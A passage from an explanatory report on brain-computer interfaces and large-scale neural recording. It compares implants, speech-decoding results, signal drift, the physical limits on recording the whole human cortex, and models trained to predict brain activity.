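| Columbia chip | 1,024 of 65,536 | About 50 mm², or under 1 mm² at full detail | Not on a large scale | 64 days | Pigs and monkeys |
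| Synchron Stentrode | 16 | A few centimetres along one vein | No | At least a year | Home users |
| Neuropixels | 384 of 960 | A single track through the cortex | Yes | Tens of minutes | Surgery patients |

Channel count is therefore a poor measure of what an implant can record unless you also know how far its electrodes are from the neurons. Neuralink's implant, Layer 7 and the Columbia chip all read about 1,000 channels, but only Neuralink's electrodes routinely sit close enough to tell one neuron's signals from another's.

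### Human trials at the end of 2026

Neuralink has implanted its device in more than 30 people. On 25 November 2026 it announced that the FDA had approved LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial tests whether a device is safe and effective enough for regulators to approve its sale. Neuralink's earlier trials were feasibility studies, which are smaller and focus on safety and on whether the device works at all. Dent (2026), in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, reports that the trial is for people with ALS. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that the announcement did not give the number of participants or the length of the trial. Silverman also stresses that the FDA approved only the trial, so the implant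 remains experimental.

Most public knowledge of Neuralink's participants concerns controlling computers. The British study, GB-PRIME, tests whether people with spinal cord injury or motor neurone disease can use the implant to operate devices. It has seven participants, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. A separate study, VOICE, aims to restore speech. In September 2026, Neuralink released a video of its third participant, a man with ALS named Terry, communicating through the implant, according to Quintet's *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (2026).

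Paradromics is at an earlier stage. The FDA allowed its feasibility study in November 2025, and surgeons implanted the first long-term Connexus device in June 2026. The recipient is a Michigan woman in her 60s whose motor neuron disease has severely slurred her speech. In September, Paradromics announced that she had used the implant to answer open questions and talk to her grandchildren by phone. The company quoted two replies that the system decoded without error, but gave no overall error rate or speed. In October the FDA dropped a rule that participants must live within four hours' drive of a trial site, so Paradromics can now recruit across the country, though the study still has only three centres.

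The companies also compete on the number of human participants. Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (June 2025) described Neuralink as the leader in funding and media attention but far behind firms that entered the market earlier. University trials with Utah arrays have a longer record, and university groups have published most of the detailed evidence on implanted speech decoding.

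### How well implants decode speech

In 2023 a Stanford team used implants to decode the attempted speech of a person with ALS at 62 words a minute, with a 125,000-word vocabulary and a word error rate of 23.8%. The same year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco used electrodes on the brain's surface to decode a paralysed woman's attempted speech at 78 words a minute, with a word error rate of about 25% but a vocabulary of only 1,024 words.

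The best peer-reviewed result now comes from Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis. Before his implant, their participant communicated at about six or seven words a minute, using a head-controlled mouse or speaking through someone trained to understand him. With the BCI he averaged 56 words a minute in his own conversations and produced nearly two million words. He rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, counting those he had fixed with the correction tool.

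The system's accuracy depended on how he spoke. In tests with prompted sentences, it got more than 99% of words right when he tried to produce sound, at about 31 words a minute. He found this tiring and switched to moving his face silently, which raised his speed in the tests to about 50 words a minute but lowered accuracy to 96.5%. The researchers think the two ways of speaking may produce different patterns of neural activity. They later introduced a more accurate decoder, so these figures may understate how well silent speech now works.

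On 28 October 2026, Neuralink posted that one VOICE participant had reached a faster rate, 75 words a minute, in the first week of use, with a word error rate of 5.8% and a 125,000-word vocabulary. Press reports of the figure all trace back to Neuralink's own account. The study's lead researcher, Nader Pouratian, presented the data at a meeting of ALS specialists. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the company has published no full paper and has not said what task the participant performed. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, adds that 75 could be a peak or an average.

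| System | Task | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate | Published in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | Prompted sentences | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% | Journal |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Prompted sentences | 1,024 | 78 | About 25% | Journal |
| Card and colleagues, with voice | Prompted sentences | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% | Journal |
| Card and colleagues, silent | Prompted sentences | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% | Journal |
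| Card and colleagues, daily life | Conversation | 125,000 | 56 | Not measured; 53% of sentences exactly right | Journal |
| Neuralink, 2026 | Not stated | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% | Company post |
| Paradromics, 2026 | Conversation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Company statement |

The missing description of Neuralink's task matters because conversation is much harder than repeating sentences from a screen. Card and colleagues couldn't measure a word error rate in conversation, since only the participant knew what he had meant to say. Their other figures allow a rough estimate. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, and 53.3% of them were exactly right at the first attempt. If each word had the same independent chance $e$ of being wrong, then

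$$(1-e)^{10.7} = 0.533,$$

which gives an $e$ of about 6%. The true rate was probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in bad sentences, and the figure covers nearly two years that include older versions of the decoder.

If Neuralink's participant was talking freely, an error rate of 5.8% at 75 words a minute would match or beat the best academic system. If the participant was reading prompts, Neuralink's system was faster than the Davis system but made more mistakes. That would still be a strong result for the first week, since the error rate is about a quarter of the 2023 Stanford system's.

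VOICE was designed mainly to test safety rather than to settle this question. Its planned enrolment is about six people who lost the ability to communicate because of ALS, stroke or spinal cord injury. The main measure is the number of harmful events linked to the device or surgery in the first 12 months, and speech performance is a secondary measure.

### Why recordings fade and drift

When an electrode enters the brain, it tears small blood vessels and sets off an immune response. Over the following weeks, support cells form a scar around it, and some nearby neurons die or lose connections. The scar pushes the remaining neurons further away, and an extra few hundredths of a millimetre can be enough to lose a spike. The electrode's insulation can also break down over the years. Surface devices cause less harm, but still some. In a pig implanted with the Columbia chip, the researchers found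 mild inflammation beneath the device and a small injury near its edge, probably from the insertion tool.

Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, lost signal in the weeks after his surgery because a number of the implant's threads pulled out of his brain. His control of the cursor slowed, according to a company update reported by Fierce Biotech. About 85% of the threads came out, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. If each lost thread took all 16 of its electrodes with it, roughly 150 of the 1,024 remained useful. Neuralink rewrote its software to use the combined activity of many neurons, and said that his control then became better than before. The company also planned to insert threads deeper in later patients. Musk estimated that about 400 electrodes were providing signals in the second participant, according to Popular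 Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

Stiff arrays have held up better in the best-documented cases. In Card and colleagues' participant, more than 90% of the electrodes on each array still detected spikes after 19 months. Paradromics reports more than four years of stable recordings in two sheep, with no electrode movement. The sheep results are encouraging for Connexus, but a sheep's brain is smaller than a person's and two animals are a small sample.

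A working electrode may record different signals from day to day, a problem called drift. Small movements of the brain bring some neurons closer and take others out of range, and the person's own habits change. To measure drift, Card and colleagues calculated how much the activity at each electrode rose or fell when the participant spoke. They then compared the pattern across each array on different days, using a score on which 1 means an identical pattern. On three of the four arrays, the average score stayed above 0.6 even for days more than 18 months apart. The fourth array responded little to speech in the first place.

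Patterns that similar allow the decoder to reuse old data, but they still differ enough to cause errors, so it has to adjust. For each day, it learns a correction, which is a set of numbers it adds to the incoming signals before decoding them. It creates the new day's correction after five or six sentences. The participant chooses to read between zero and 20 prompted sentences at the start of a day. The cursor decoder needs more calibration, about nine minutes a day. In Springer Nature Communities' *Behind the Paper*, Nicholas Card writes that home use was practical partly because there was no long daily recalibration.

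Surface electrodes tend to drift less because each one averages over many neurons, so losing a few makes little difference. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with ALS whose surface implant recognized six spoken commands for three months without recalibration. It also describes someone who used an implant at home for about seven years without a major technical failure. These systems did easier tasks than decoding free speech, so their stability doesn't show that a surface implant could decode a large vocabulary for as long without adjustment.

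### What the recordings contain as training data

The largest detailed record of speech from an implant comes from one man, the participant in Card and colleagues' study. He produced 1.96 million words, which at 56 words a minute is about 580 hours of attempted speech. The other roughly 3,200 hours of use include listening, resting and operating his computer. He could also turn on a privacy mode that stopped the system from saving data, so the record leaves out whatever he chose to keep private.

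The saved signals contain much less than the electrodes pick up. The equipment takes 7.68 million voltage readings a second across its 256 electrodes and reduces them 300-fold, to 25,600 numbers a second for the decoder. Those numbers count spikes at each electrode without sorting them by neuron. Unsorted counts work well for decoding speech, but a researcher who wanted to model how individual neurons interact would have to go back to the raw voltages and sort the spikes by neuron first.

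Nearly all long-term BCI recordings come from areas that control movement, because the implants are meant to restore movement or speech. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a review of such trials, lists electrodes in the speech area of one participant and in the hand area of others. An implant in these areas mainly captures the commands for saying a sentence or moving a hand, and much less of how the person decided what to say. Paradromics is also looking for earlier stages of this process. It says that its first participant's recordings show distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech, as well as structure related to listening and to preparing to speak. Its chief executive, Matt Angle, calls the device a "conduit between human intention and AI", meaning a way for people to control AI models. The company's announcement does not propose training those models on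 the recordings.

The people in these trials are also few and unusual. They have ALS, a spinal cord injury, damage from a stroke or a similar condition, since healthy volunteers can't ethically have brain surgery just to provide data. Patients having brain surgery for other reasons provide recordings from more areas, including those that process sound and language, but doctors choose where to place the electrodes based on medical need. Pooling data across participants is difficult because no two implants record the same neurons. A model trained on several people has to learn how each person's channels relate to the others', just as the Davis decoder has to learn a correction for each new day.

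Labels for attempted speech are also harder to check than labels for photographs, which anyone can compare with the image. When a paralysed person attempts a sentence, only that person knows what it was. Card and colleagues trained their decoder on prompted sentences and on conversational ones that their participant had confirmed as correct. This keeps wrong labels out of the training data, but it also excludes many of the sentences that the decoder got wrong, which would be the most useful for improving it.

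## How far is present recording from covering the whole cortex?

Coverage depends on the resolution. fMRI already covers the whole cortex, using about 40,000 voxels of the size described earlier. The sharpest scanners are approaching the scale of cortical columns, patches roughly half a millimetre across whose neurons tend to respond to similar things. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) cites a whole-brain scan with voxels 0.56 millimetres wide. At the average density, a voxel that small holds about 6,000 cortical neurons, compared with about 400,000 in the larger voxels.

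Recording every neuron in the human cortex separately would take about 16 billion signals, and no method comes close to that. Zanichelli and colleagues count a brain as fully recorded only if a method captures more than 90% of its neurons at once. Nobody has done this in any animal. Even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, researchers have recorded only about half of the roughly 300 neurons at once.

### How many doublings remain

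The implants with the most channels in people read 1,024 at once. If each channel carried exactly one neuron, covering the cortex would take about 24 doublings:

$$\log_2\left(\frac{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}024}\right) \approx 23.9$$

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording used 56 studies from five decades to estimate that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled every 7.4 years, according to Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, a running list of such studies, still gives a doubling time of about seven years.

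Other estimates are shorter, partly because they come from different ways of fitting the trend. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, which also cites an update by Stevenson, fits a line only to recordings made since 1990. xcorr's blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) uses one model that gives more weight to the largest recordings and another in which the growth rate increases. Stevenson then reanalysed the data with similar models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years.

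| Estimate for electrode recordings | Doubling time | Time for 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7.4 years | About 180 years |
| Stevenson's update | 6 years | About 145 years |
| *NeuroAI for AI Safety* | 5.2 years | About 125 years |
| xcorr, more weight on large recordings | 4.5 years | About 110 years |
| xcorr, accelerating growth | 3.6 years in 2021 | About 85 years, or less if growth keeps accelerating |

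The trend has held so far. Stevenson and Kording predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and Musacchio notes that recordings of hundreds to thousands are now routine in laboratories. But extending the trend by a century or more is risky. The trend is based on the largest recordings in any species, most of which come from animals. Nine of the ten largest electrode recordings in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* used Neuropixels probes with several shanks. Researchers can record more neurons by inserting more shanks, but each one displaces more tissue. Errors in the starting point matter much less. If today's implants record only 100 neurons, reaching the whole cortex would take just over three more doublings.

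A new technique could also outpace the trend, as microscope imaging has in animals. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* estimates that the number of neurons recorded by imaging doubles every 1.6 years. The record in mouse cortex is about a million neurons. Reaching the 16 billion in the human cortex would take 14 more doublings, or about 22 years at that rate. The imaging methods behind this trend don't yet work in humans, so this is not a forecast for people.

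### The data rate

A neuron rarely fires more than once in a millisecond, so one bit per neuron per millisecond is enough to record whether it fired. For 16 billion neurons, that comes to 16 terabits (2 terabytes) a second, or about 170 petabytes a day.

Most of those bits would be zeros, so they would compress well. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, estimate the smallest number of bits per second that could describe one neuron's spikes:

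$$H = -f\left[p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the number of samples per second (1,000) and $p$ is the chance of a spike in any one sample. A neuron that fires five times a second has a $p$ of 0.005 and needs about 45 bits a second instead of 1,000. If every cortical neuron fired at that rate, the total would fall to about 0.7 terabits a second. Zanichelli and colleagues give typical resting rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second in human recordings. At one spike a second, the total would be about 0.2 terabits a second, almost 90 times smaller than the uncompressed total. Neurons also tend to fire in related patterns, which could allow further compression.

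These figures assume that the device has already detected each spike and worked out which neuron produced it. Sending the raw voltage would require a far higher data rate. With one electrode per neuron and 10,000 readings a second from each, at 10 bits per reading, the rate would be 1,600 terabits a second.

A few optical fibres could carry the compressed data, so the hard part is getting it out of living tissue. The Columbia chip described earlier sends 108 million bits a second by radio. Even if each neuron fired only once a second, transmitting data from the whole cortex would take about 1,700 such links.

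### Electrodes and displaced tissue

Marblestone and colleagues worked out what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain, which has about 75 million neurons in less than half a cubic centimetre. They assumed that the equipment could displace at most 1% of the brain's volume. They called this limit a first guess, and the equipment in the animal experiments they cite displaced less than 0.1%.

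The number of electrodes depends on how far away each one can detect a spike. The voltage falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) roughly every 28 micrometres. If a neuron right beside the electrode produces a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, the signal sinks to the level of the noise at a distance of

$$r = 28 \times \ln(100) \approx 130\ \text{micrometres}$$

Making the signal ten times clearer would extend the distance at which an electrode can detect a neuron's spikes to only about 190 micrometres. Even so, the number of electrodes needed to detect every neuron's spikes in a mouse brain would fall from about 130,000 to 38,000, because that number is inversely proportional to the cube of the distance.

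Detecting a spike is easier than identifying the neuron that fired it. In the mouse brain, about 800 neurons lie within 130 micrometres of an electrode, and a single voltage trace probably can't carry enough information to separate them all. Marblestone and colleagues estimated that one electrode could distinguish at most roughly 100 neurons, and that the best software at the time could distinguish about 10. The review *Emerging Penetrating Neural Electrodes* says that electrodes can reliably distinguish neurons only within about 50 micrometres. Recording the whole human cortex at 10 neurons per electrode would take 1.6 billion electrodes.

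Wires take up more room than the electrodes. In a mouse, 7.5 million electrodes with wires 4 millimetres long would stay within the 1% limit only if each wire were less than about 0.4 micrometres thick. Chip factories can make features that small, but nobody knows how to insulate millions of wires of that size and insert them into a brain. Many wires in a human brain would also have to be longer.

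### Heat and wireless links

Putting electronics inside the brain would shorten the wires, but the electronics produce heat. Marblestone and colleagues allow a rise of 2°C, which limits a device in a mouse brain to about 40 milliwatts, or half a nanowatt per neuron. An amplifier quiet enough to pick up spikes needs at least 60 nanowatts. If 10 neurons shared one amplifier, that would be 6 nanowatts per neuron, 12 times the limit, and real amplifiers use several times more. Human cortical neurons are further apart, so the limit per neuron would be several times higher, but still too low.

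Radio antennas also generally have to be about one wavelength apart to send separate streams of data at the same frequency. That is 3 centimetres at 10 gigahertz, so only a few dozen would fit in a human brain. Higher frequencies have shorter wavelengths, but tissue absorbs them more strongly. Infrared light and ultrasound are more promising. Ultrasound at 10 megahertz has a wavelength of 0.15 millimetres, so many small devices could transmit at once.

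Those devices would also need power. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that delivering 10 microwatts to a cell-sized chip with infrared light would require about 300 kilowatts per square metre at the chip, roughly 300 times the intensity of full sunlight.

### Scattered light and folded cortex

Microscopes need no wires, but brain tissue scatters visible light within a fraction of a millimetre. Two-photon microscopes use infrared light, which scatters less. A fluorescent molecule glows only when two infrared photons hit it at almost the same time, which happens only where the laser is focused. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these microscopes reach about 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into the cortex, and three-photon versions reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres. The human cortex is about 2.5 millimetres thick on average, so neither type reaches the bottom.

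The lasers also heat the tissue. Sending one typical pulse to each neuron in a mouse brain every millisecond would deliver about 10 watts, 250 times the heat limit. Much brighter indicators could reduce the power needed, but Marblestone and colleagues knew of no fluorescent protein that was bright enough.

The folds of the human cortex make access harder still. A mouse's cortex is smooth, so a window in the skull exposes much of it. About two-thirds of the human cortex lies inside folds, some more than two centimetres deep. To place electrodes or lenses there, surgeons would have to open the folds without damaging the blood vessels that run through them.

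### The largest recordings in animals

Most of the largest animal recordings use calcium imaging. When a neuron fires a spike, calcium flows into it. Researchers give the neurons a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium, and a microscope records the flashes. The glow outlasts the spike by tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so closely spaced spikes blur together. Voltage imaging, which uses proteins that respond to the neuron's voltage, can show individual spikes, but the microscope has to take hundreds of images a second.

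Zebrafish larvae suit both methods because they are transparent and have only about 100,000 neurons. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva by lighting up one thin sheet of its brain at a time. They imaged the brain about once a second for about two hours. Another team used voltage imaging to record 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at more than 200 images a second, but presented data from only one fish.

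The largest mouse recordings use light beads microscopy, which captures up to a million cortical neurons at two images a second. The mouse cortex has about 8.6 million neurons, so this is roughly one in nine. *Neurophotonic tools for microscopic measurements and manipulation* describes how the method saves time by splitting each laser pulse into 30 smaller ones, which are focused at different depths and arrive one after another. The arrival time of the glow shows which depth it came from, so the microscope covers all 30 depths almost at once. The glow from each pulse has to fade before the next arrives, which limits how close together the pulses can be.

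*FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo* reports a recording with fewer neurons but greater depth. It covered 14,005 neurons through the full thickness of a mouse's visual cortex, and each pass through the volume took 0.37 seconds.

| Recording | Neurons at once | Images per second | Neuron readings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish larva, calcium | Over 70,000 | About 1 | About 70,000 |
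| Zebrafish larva, voltage | 25,000–33,000 | Over 200 | 5–7 million |
| Mouse cortex, calcium (light beads) | Up to 1 million | 2 | 2 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, calcium (FACED 2.0) | 14,005 | 2.7 | 38,000 |
| Mouse cortex, voltage | Over 300 | 400 | 120,000 |
| Human cortex, every neuron each millisecond | 16 billion | 1,000 | 16 trillion |

The best animal recording falls short of the human target by a factor of more than two million on the measure in the last column. The animals in these experiments also had their heads held still. A microscope light enough for a mouse to carry records only about 1,000 neurons at once.

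None of these methods carries over easily to people. The human brain is never transparent, and even zebrafish larvae lose much of their transparency after a week or two. *Snapshot 3D at the speed frontier*, a review of microscopes that capture a whole volume in one exposure, reports that these microscopes can image the entire brain of a zebrafish larva but only thousands of neurons in the mouse cortex, where light scatters.

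Mouse imaging experiments need a glass window in the skull and neurons that make a foreign protein. Researchers either breed mice with the gene for that protein or inject a virus that carries the gene. In a person, the virus would have to reach billions of healthy neurons, and those neurons would have to keep making the protein without harm. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that such imaging is not currently viable in humans.

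### Proposed routes to the human cortex

Marblestone and colleagues found no physical law against recording every neuron in the mouse brain, although every existing method needed to improve by orders of magnitude. They calculated that processing one bit per neuron per millisecond could in principle take about 16 nanowatts for the whole mouse brain, less than a millionth of the heat limit. Zanichelli and colleagues have good reasons to doubt that present methods will scale, but the physics does not justify calling complete single-neuron coverage of the human brain "permanently out of reach", as they do. The proposals below try to close the gap in different ways, and none has recorded single neurons across even a small region of human cortex.

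**Tiled chips.** The electrodes on the Columbia chip cover about 50 square millimetres, so covering the cortex would take about 4,000 chips, most of them inside folds. The current design would leave gaps because the chip is almost three times as large as its electrode area. The chip records mainly field potentials, so complete coverage would map local activity in great detail but would not separate the signals of individual neurons. Researchers have tested the chip only in animals.

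Electrodes inside the cortex can distinguish individual neurons, but far too few would fit to record the whole cortex. At 10 neurons per electrode, recording every neuron would take about 1.6 million implants with 1,024 electrodes each. Only about 440 implants the size of Neuralink's would fit on the cortex, even if it were spread out flat.

**Ultrasound with molecular reporters.** Zanichelli and colleagues cite a report by the developer Forest Neurotech that its ultrasound probes can image over 30% of the human brain, but these probes measure blood. To detect neural activity more directly, researchers have modified gas vesicles, hollow protein shells that reflect ultrasound, so that their signal changes with calcium. Cells can make the vesicles if given the right genes. Merge Labs plans to combine molecules with ultrasound, which could lead in this direction.

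The calcium-sensing vesicles take 3.5 seconds to reach half their full signal, and getting neurons to make enough of them is still difficult. Their resolution so far is about 0.1 millimetres, and a cube of cortex that wide holds around 30 neurons. Ultrasound at 100 megahertz could resolve single cells, but brain tissue weakens it 100,000-fold per centimetre. With equipment that can detect an echo 100 million times weaker than the outgoing pulse, the usable depth would be about 8 millimetres. That is enough to reach the exposed cortex but not the deeper folds. Ultrasound at this frequency would also require an opening in the skull, because bone blocks it almost completely.

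**Neural dust** consists of tiny implants that use ultrasound for both power and communication. An external device sends a pulse, and the electrical activity beside each implant changes the echo. Researchers have recorded from nerves and muscles in rodents this way. Designers hope to shrink the implants to between 0.05 and 0.1 millimetres.

Even the smaller size is too large for whole-cortex recording. If each implant were a cube 0.05 millimetres wide and recorded 10 neurons, the cortex would need 1.6 billion implants, which would take up 200 of its roughly 500 cubic centimetres. To stay within the 1% limit, each implant would have to distinguish about 400 neurons, well above the number Marblestone and colleagues estimate one electrode can distinguish. Neural dust looks better suited to recording many scattered points than to recording every neuron.

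In *Scalable Brain-AI Integration with Single Neuron Resolution*, Hope, Wells and Sutton propose sensors called nanofids, each about one micrometre wide. A nanofid would sit inside a neuron and emit its own near-infrared code whenever the neuron was active. Optical fibres would collect the light, and the neurons would need no genetic modification. They want to use the signals to connect human thought with AI. Their summary describes goals but reports no experimental results.

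The light itself would not necessarily overheat the brain. In a similar hypothetical design, Marblestone and colleagues assume that each neuron emits about 10,000 infrared photons per millisecond. For the whole human cortex, that comes to about 20 milliwatts, compared with the roughly 15 watts the brain already uses.

Telling the signals apart would be much harder. Giving each of 16 billion neurons its own code would take at least 34 bits per code. If each neuron fired once a second, about 16 million would fire every millisecond, and their light would scatter and overlap on its way to the fibres. The developers would also need a way to get a sensor into every neuron. A useful first test would be to read a few hundred nanofids at once in a living animal, using electrodes to check that each code matches the spikes of the right neuron.

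## How well do models trained on recordings predict brain activity?

No device records every neuron in the human cortex, but researchers already train large models on existing recordings. *Introducing TRIBE v2* (Meta, 2026) calls one of these models "a digital twin of human neural activity". The accuracy of that description depends on which of two tasks the model performs.

Response prediction is the job of an encoding model, which goes from a stimulus, such as a film, to brain activity. In forecasting, a model receives a stretch of brain activity and predicts what the activity will do next. If $r_t$ is the activity at time $t$ and $s_t$ is the stimulus, the tasks are

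$$\text{response prediction: } \hat{r}_t = f(s_1,\dots,s_t) \qquad \text{forecasting: } \hat{r}_{t+h} = g(r_1,\dots,r_t)$$

where $h$ is how far ahead the forecast reaches. A forecasting model may also receive the stimulus.

Most of the large models, including TRIBE v2, predict the brain's response to a stimulus. Only forecasting, which predicts brain activity from earlier activity, directly tests a model of cortical dynamics. When a person lies awake in a dark, silent scanner, their brain activity keeps changing, but a response model has no stimulus to work from, so it predicts almost the same activity throughout. A forecasting model could still do well if it had learned how one pattern of activity leads to the next.

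### The mouse visual cortex model

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, used calcium imaging to record about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice that were watching films. A foundation model is a large model that learns from broad data and then adapts to many uses. Theirs has four modules:

- The perspective module uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looked from the mouse's position.
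- The modulation module takes in the mouse's running speed and pupil size, which indicate how alert it is.
- The core, a network with a memory of earlier frames, turns all this into a set of visual features.
- The readout assigns each neuron a position in the image and predicts its activity as a weighted sum of 512 features at that position.

The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. They then froze it and fitted only the other three modules to each new mouse. For comparison, they trained complete models on one mouse at a time.

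The models were scored by normalized correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity divided by an estimate of the noise ceiling. With the shared core, the typical neuron in a new mouse scored above 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of recording, while models trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour to reach that score. A score of 0.65 means the model explained roughly 42% of the predictable variance (0.65 squared).

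The model was trained only on natural films, but it predicted responses to still images, drifting stripes, flashing dots and moving noise. For the stripes, 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching films were enough to pass 0.55. The team also compared each neuron's preferred orientation in the mouse and in the model. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the two typically differed by 4 degrees.

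The readout weights also carried some information about anatomy, which the team had not used in training. A simple classifier used a neuron's weights to identify its type from 11 possibilities with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% for guessing. Signal quality varies with a neuron's depth, which could have explained this result, but the weights still improved the classifier's predictions when it was also given the depth.

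The model covers only part of the mouse's visual system, and the mice watched passively with their heads fixed. The model never receives recorded neural activity as an input, and its memory holds the history of the film and the mouse's behaviour, so a good score doesn't show that it has learned how the neurons influence one another.

### TRIBE v2

*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIBE v2, which predicts human fMRI responses to video, sound and text. TRIBE v2 uses three existing AI models, one for each kind of input, with their weights unchanged. A further network combines their outputs and predicts activity at 20,484 points across the cortex, once a second.

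This design relies on the finding that AI models trained only on ordinary tasks, such as recognizing objects, predict brain responses well. The neuroscientist Dan Yamins describes this finding in an interview with Weiler, *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. Much of what TRIBE v2 has learned about films and language therefore came from ordinary data. It learned from the recordings how to turn that knowledge into predicted brain responses.

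Meta describes a dataset of over 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people, but that total includes the recordings used for testing. The training set was 452 hours from 25 people, four of whom provided 269 hours.

The test datasets came from 695 other people, each recorded for a short time. Without further training, TRIBE v2 predicted their average response better than most individuals' scans did. In the dataset with the clearest signal, its correlation with the group average was close to 0.4, about twice that of the typical individual. After fine-tuning on up to an hour of one person's data, it predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a simple linear model trained on that person alone.

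The team also repeated classic experiments on the model. Its predicted responses to faces, places, bodies and written words peaked in the regions that neuroscientists already associate with each. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that Meta's evaluation left out some equally well-established findings, including retinotopy, the orderly map of the visual field across the early visual cortex. TRIBE v2 averages its visual features across the image, which discards much of the information about where things are. The mouse model's readout keeps this information, and the positions it learned for each neuron reproduced the known map.

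### RABBiT

Moussa and Toneva (2026), in *RABBiT*, built a smaller model that predicts fMRI responses to speech. It learned from six people watching the television series *Friends*. Unlike TRIBE v2, it changes the AI model it starts from, by brain-tuning a speech model while training the rest of the system. For each brain region, it then splits the predicted response of person $s$ into two parts:

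$$\hat{y}^{(s)} = \pi(z)\,\Phi + \rho(z)\,\Delta_s$$

Here $z$ summarizes the recent speech as that region uses it. $\Phi$ contains 100 response patterns that everyone shares, and $\Delta_s$ contains 15 specific to the person. The functions $\pi$ and $\rho$ determine how strongly the speech activates each pattern. For a new person, the model uses the average of the training participants' personal patterns.

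Moussa and Toneva tested RABBiT on 324 new people listening to stories. It predicted the group's average response better than TRIBE v2 in auditory regions and in language regions of the temporal lobe, and about equally well in frontal language regions. TRIBE v2 did better in one region near the back of the brain. TRIBE v2 had to run without its visual input because the participants only listened, but it is also about 80 times larger than RABBiT. Without brain-tuning, RABBiT's score fell to about 60% of the original.

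Five minutes of a new person's data were enough to improve RABBiT's predictions for that person. Adjusting the model to a new person changes about 115,000 parameters, compared with about 200 million in a conventional model fitted separately to each point on the cortex.

| Model | Input | Training recordings | Prediction | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex | Film, eye position, running speed, pupil size | Over 900 minutes from 8 mice | Activity of single neurons | New mice and new kinds of image |
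| TRIBE v2 | Video, sound, text | 452 hours from 25 people | fMRI across the cortex | 695 new people and classic experiments |
| RABBiT | Sound | Six people watching *Friends* | fMRI, mainly in speech and language regions | 324 new people |

### From slow scans to fast electrical recordings

In *Fine-Tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*, Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026) found that fine-tuning a speech model on fMRI slightly improved predictions of the brain's electrical activity, even though that activity changes a hundred times faster than the blood flow fMRI follows. The fMRI came from three people who had each listened to 18 to 20 hours of stories. The researchers then froze the model and used its features to predict recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain in a separate group of nine patients, who had heard a half-hour podcast.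 The fine-tuned features gave better predictions than the original ones in every region tested, and the gain was largest in the auditory cortex.

The scanner took one image every two seconds, which is too slow to capture fluctuations that repeat more than once every four seconds. Fine-tuning reduced the error on slower fluctuations by 1.16% and on faster ones by 0.6%. It could reduce the error on the faster ones because the speech model gets its timing from the sound, not the scans. The model probably learned from the scans which features of speech the brain responds to, and those features still change quickly.

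The researchers then cut the scans to one image every four seconds, and the gain was almost the same. Most of the usable signal in fMRI lies in fluctuations lasting 10 to 100 seconds, so the discarded images had added mostly noise. The gains are small, but surface recordings are rare and fMRI is much easier to collect.

### Forecasting activity from earlier activity

The most complete forecasting test is ZAPBench, which Lueckmann and colleagues built from their recording of a zebrafish larva's brain activity while the fish watched a series of visual patterns. Models receive either a few seconds or about four minutes of activity and forecast each of more than 70,000 neurons over the next 32 images in the recording, or roughly 30 seconds.

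Forecasts of brain activity need to be compared with a simple baseline because brain signals often change slowly. In calcium imaging, a neuron's glow lasts longer than the spike that caused it, so a forecast that the next second will look like the last one can be nearly right without accounting for how neurons interact. ZAPBench therefore compares models with naive forecasts, such as each neuron's recent average. The first models beat these baselines but left plenty of room for improvement.

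Most forecasting methods first reduce the recording to one series of numbers for each neuron. *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025) reports better forecasts from a model that worked directly on the three-dimensional video. The video preserves each neuron's position and surroundings, which are lost in the separate series. Researchers are also mapping the connections in the same fish's brain, which will let them test whether knowing the wiring improves the forecasts. All of these results come from one larva, so they don't show whether a model could forecast another fish's activity.

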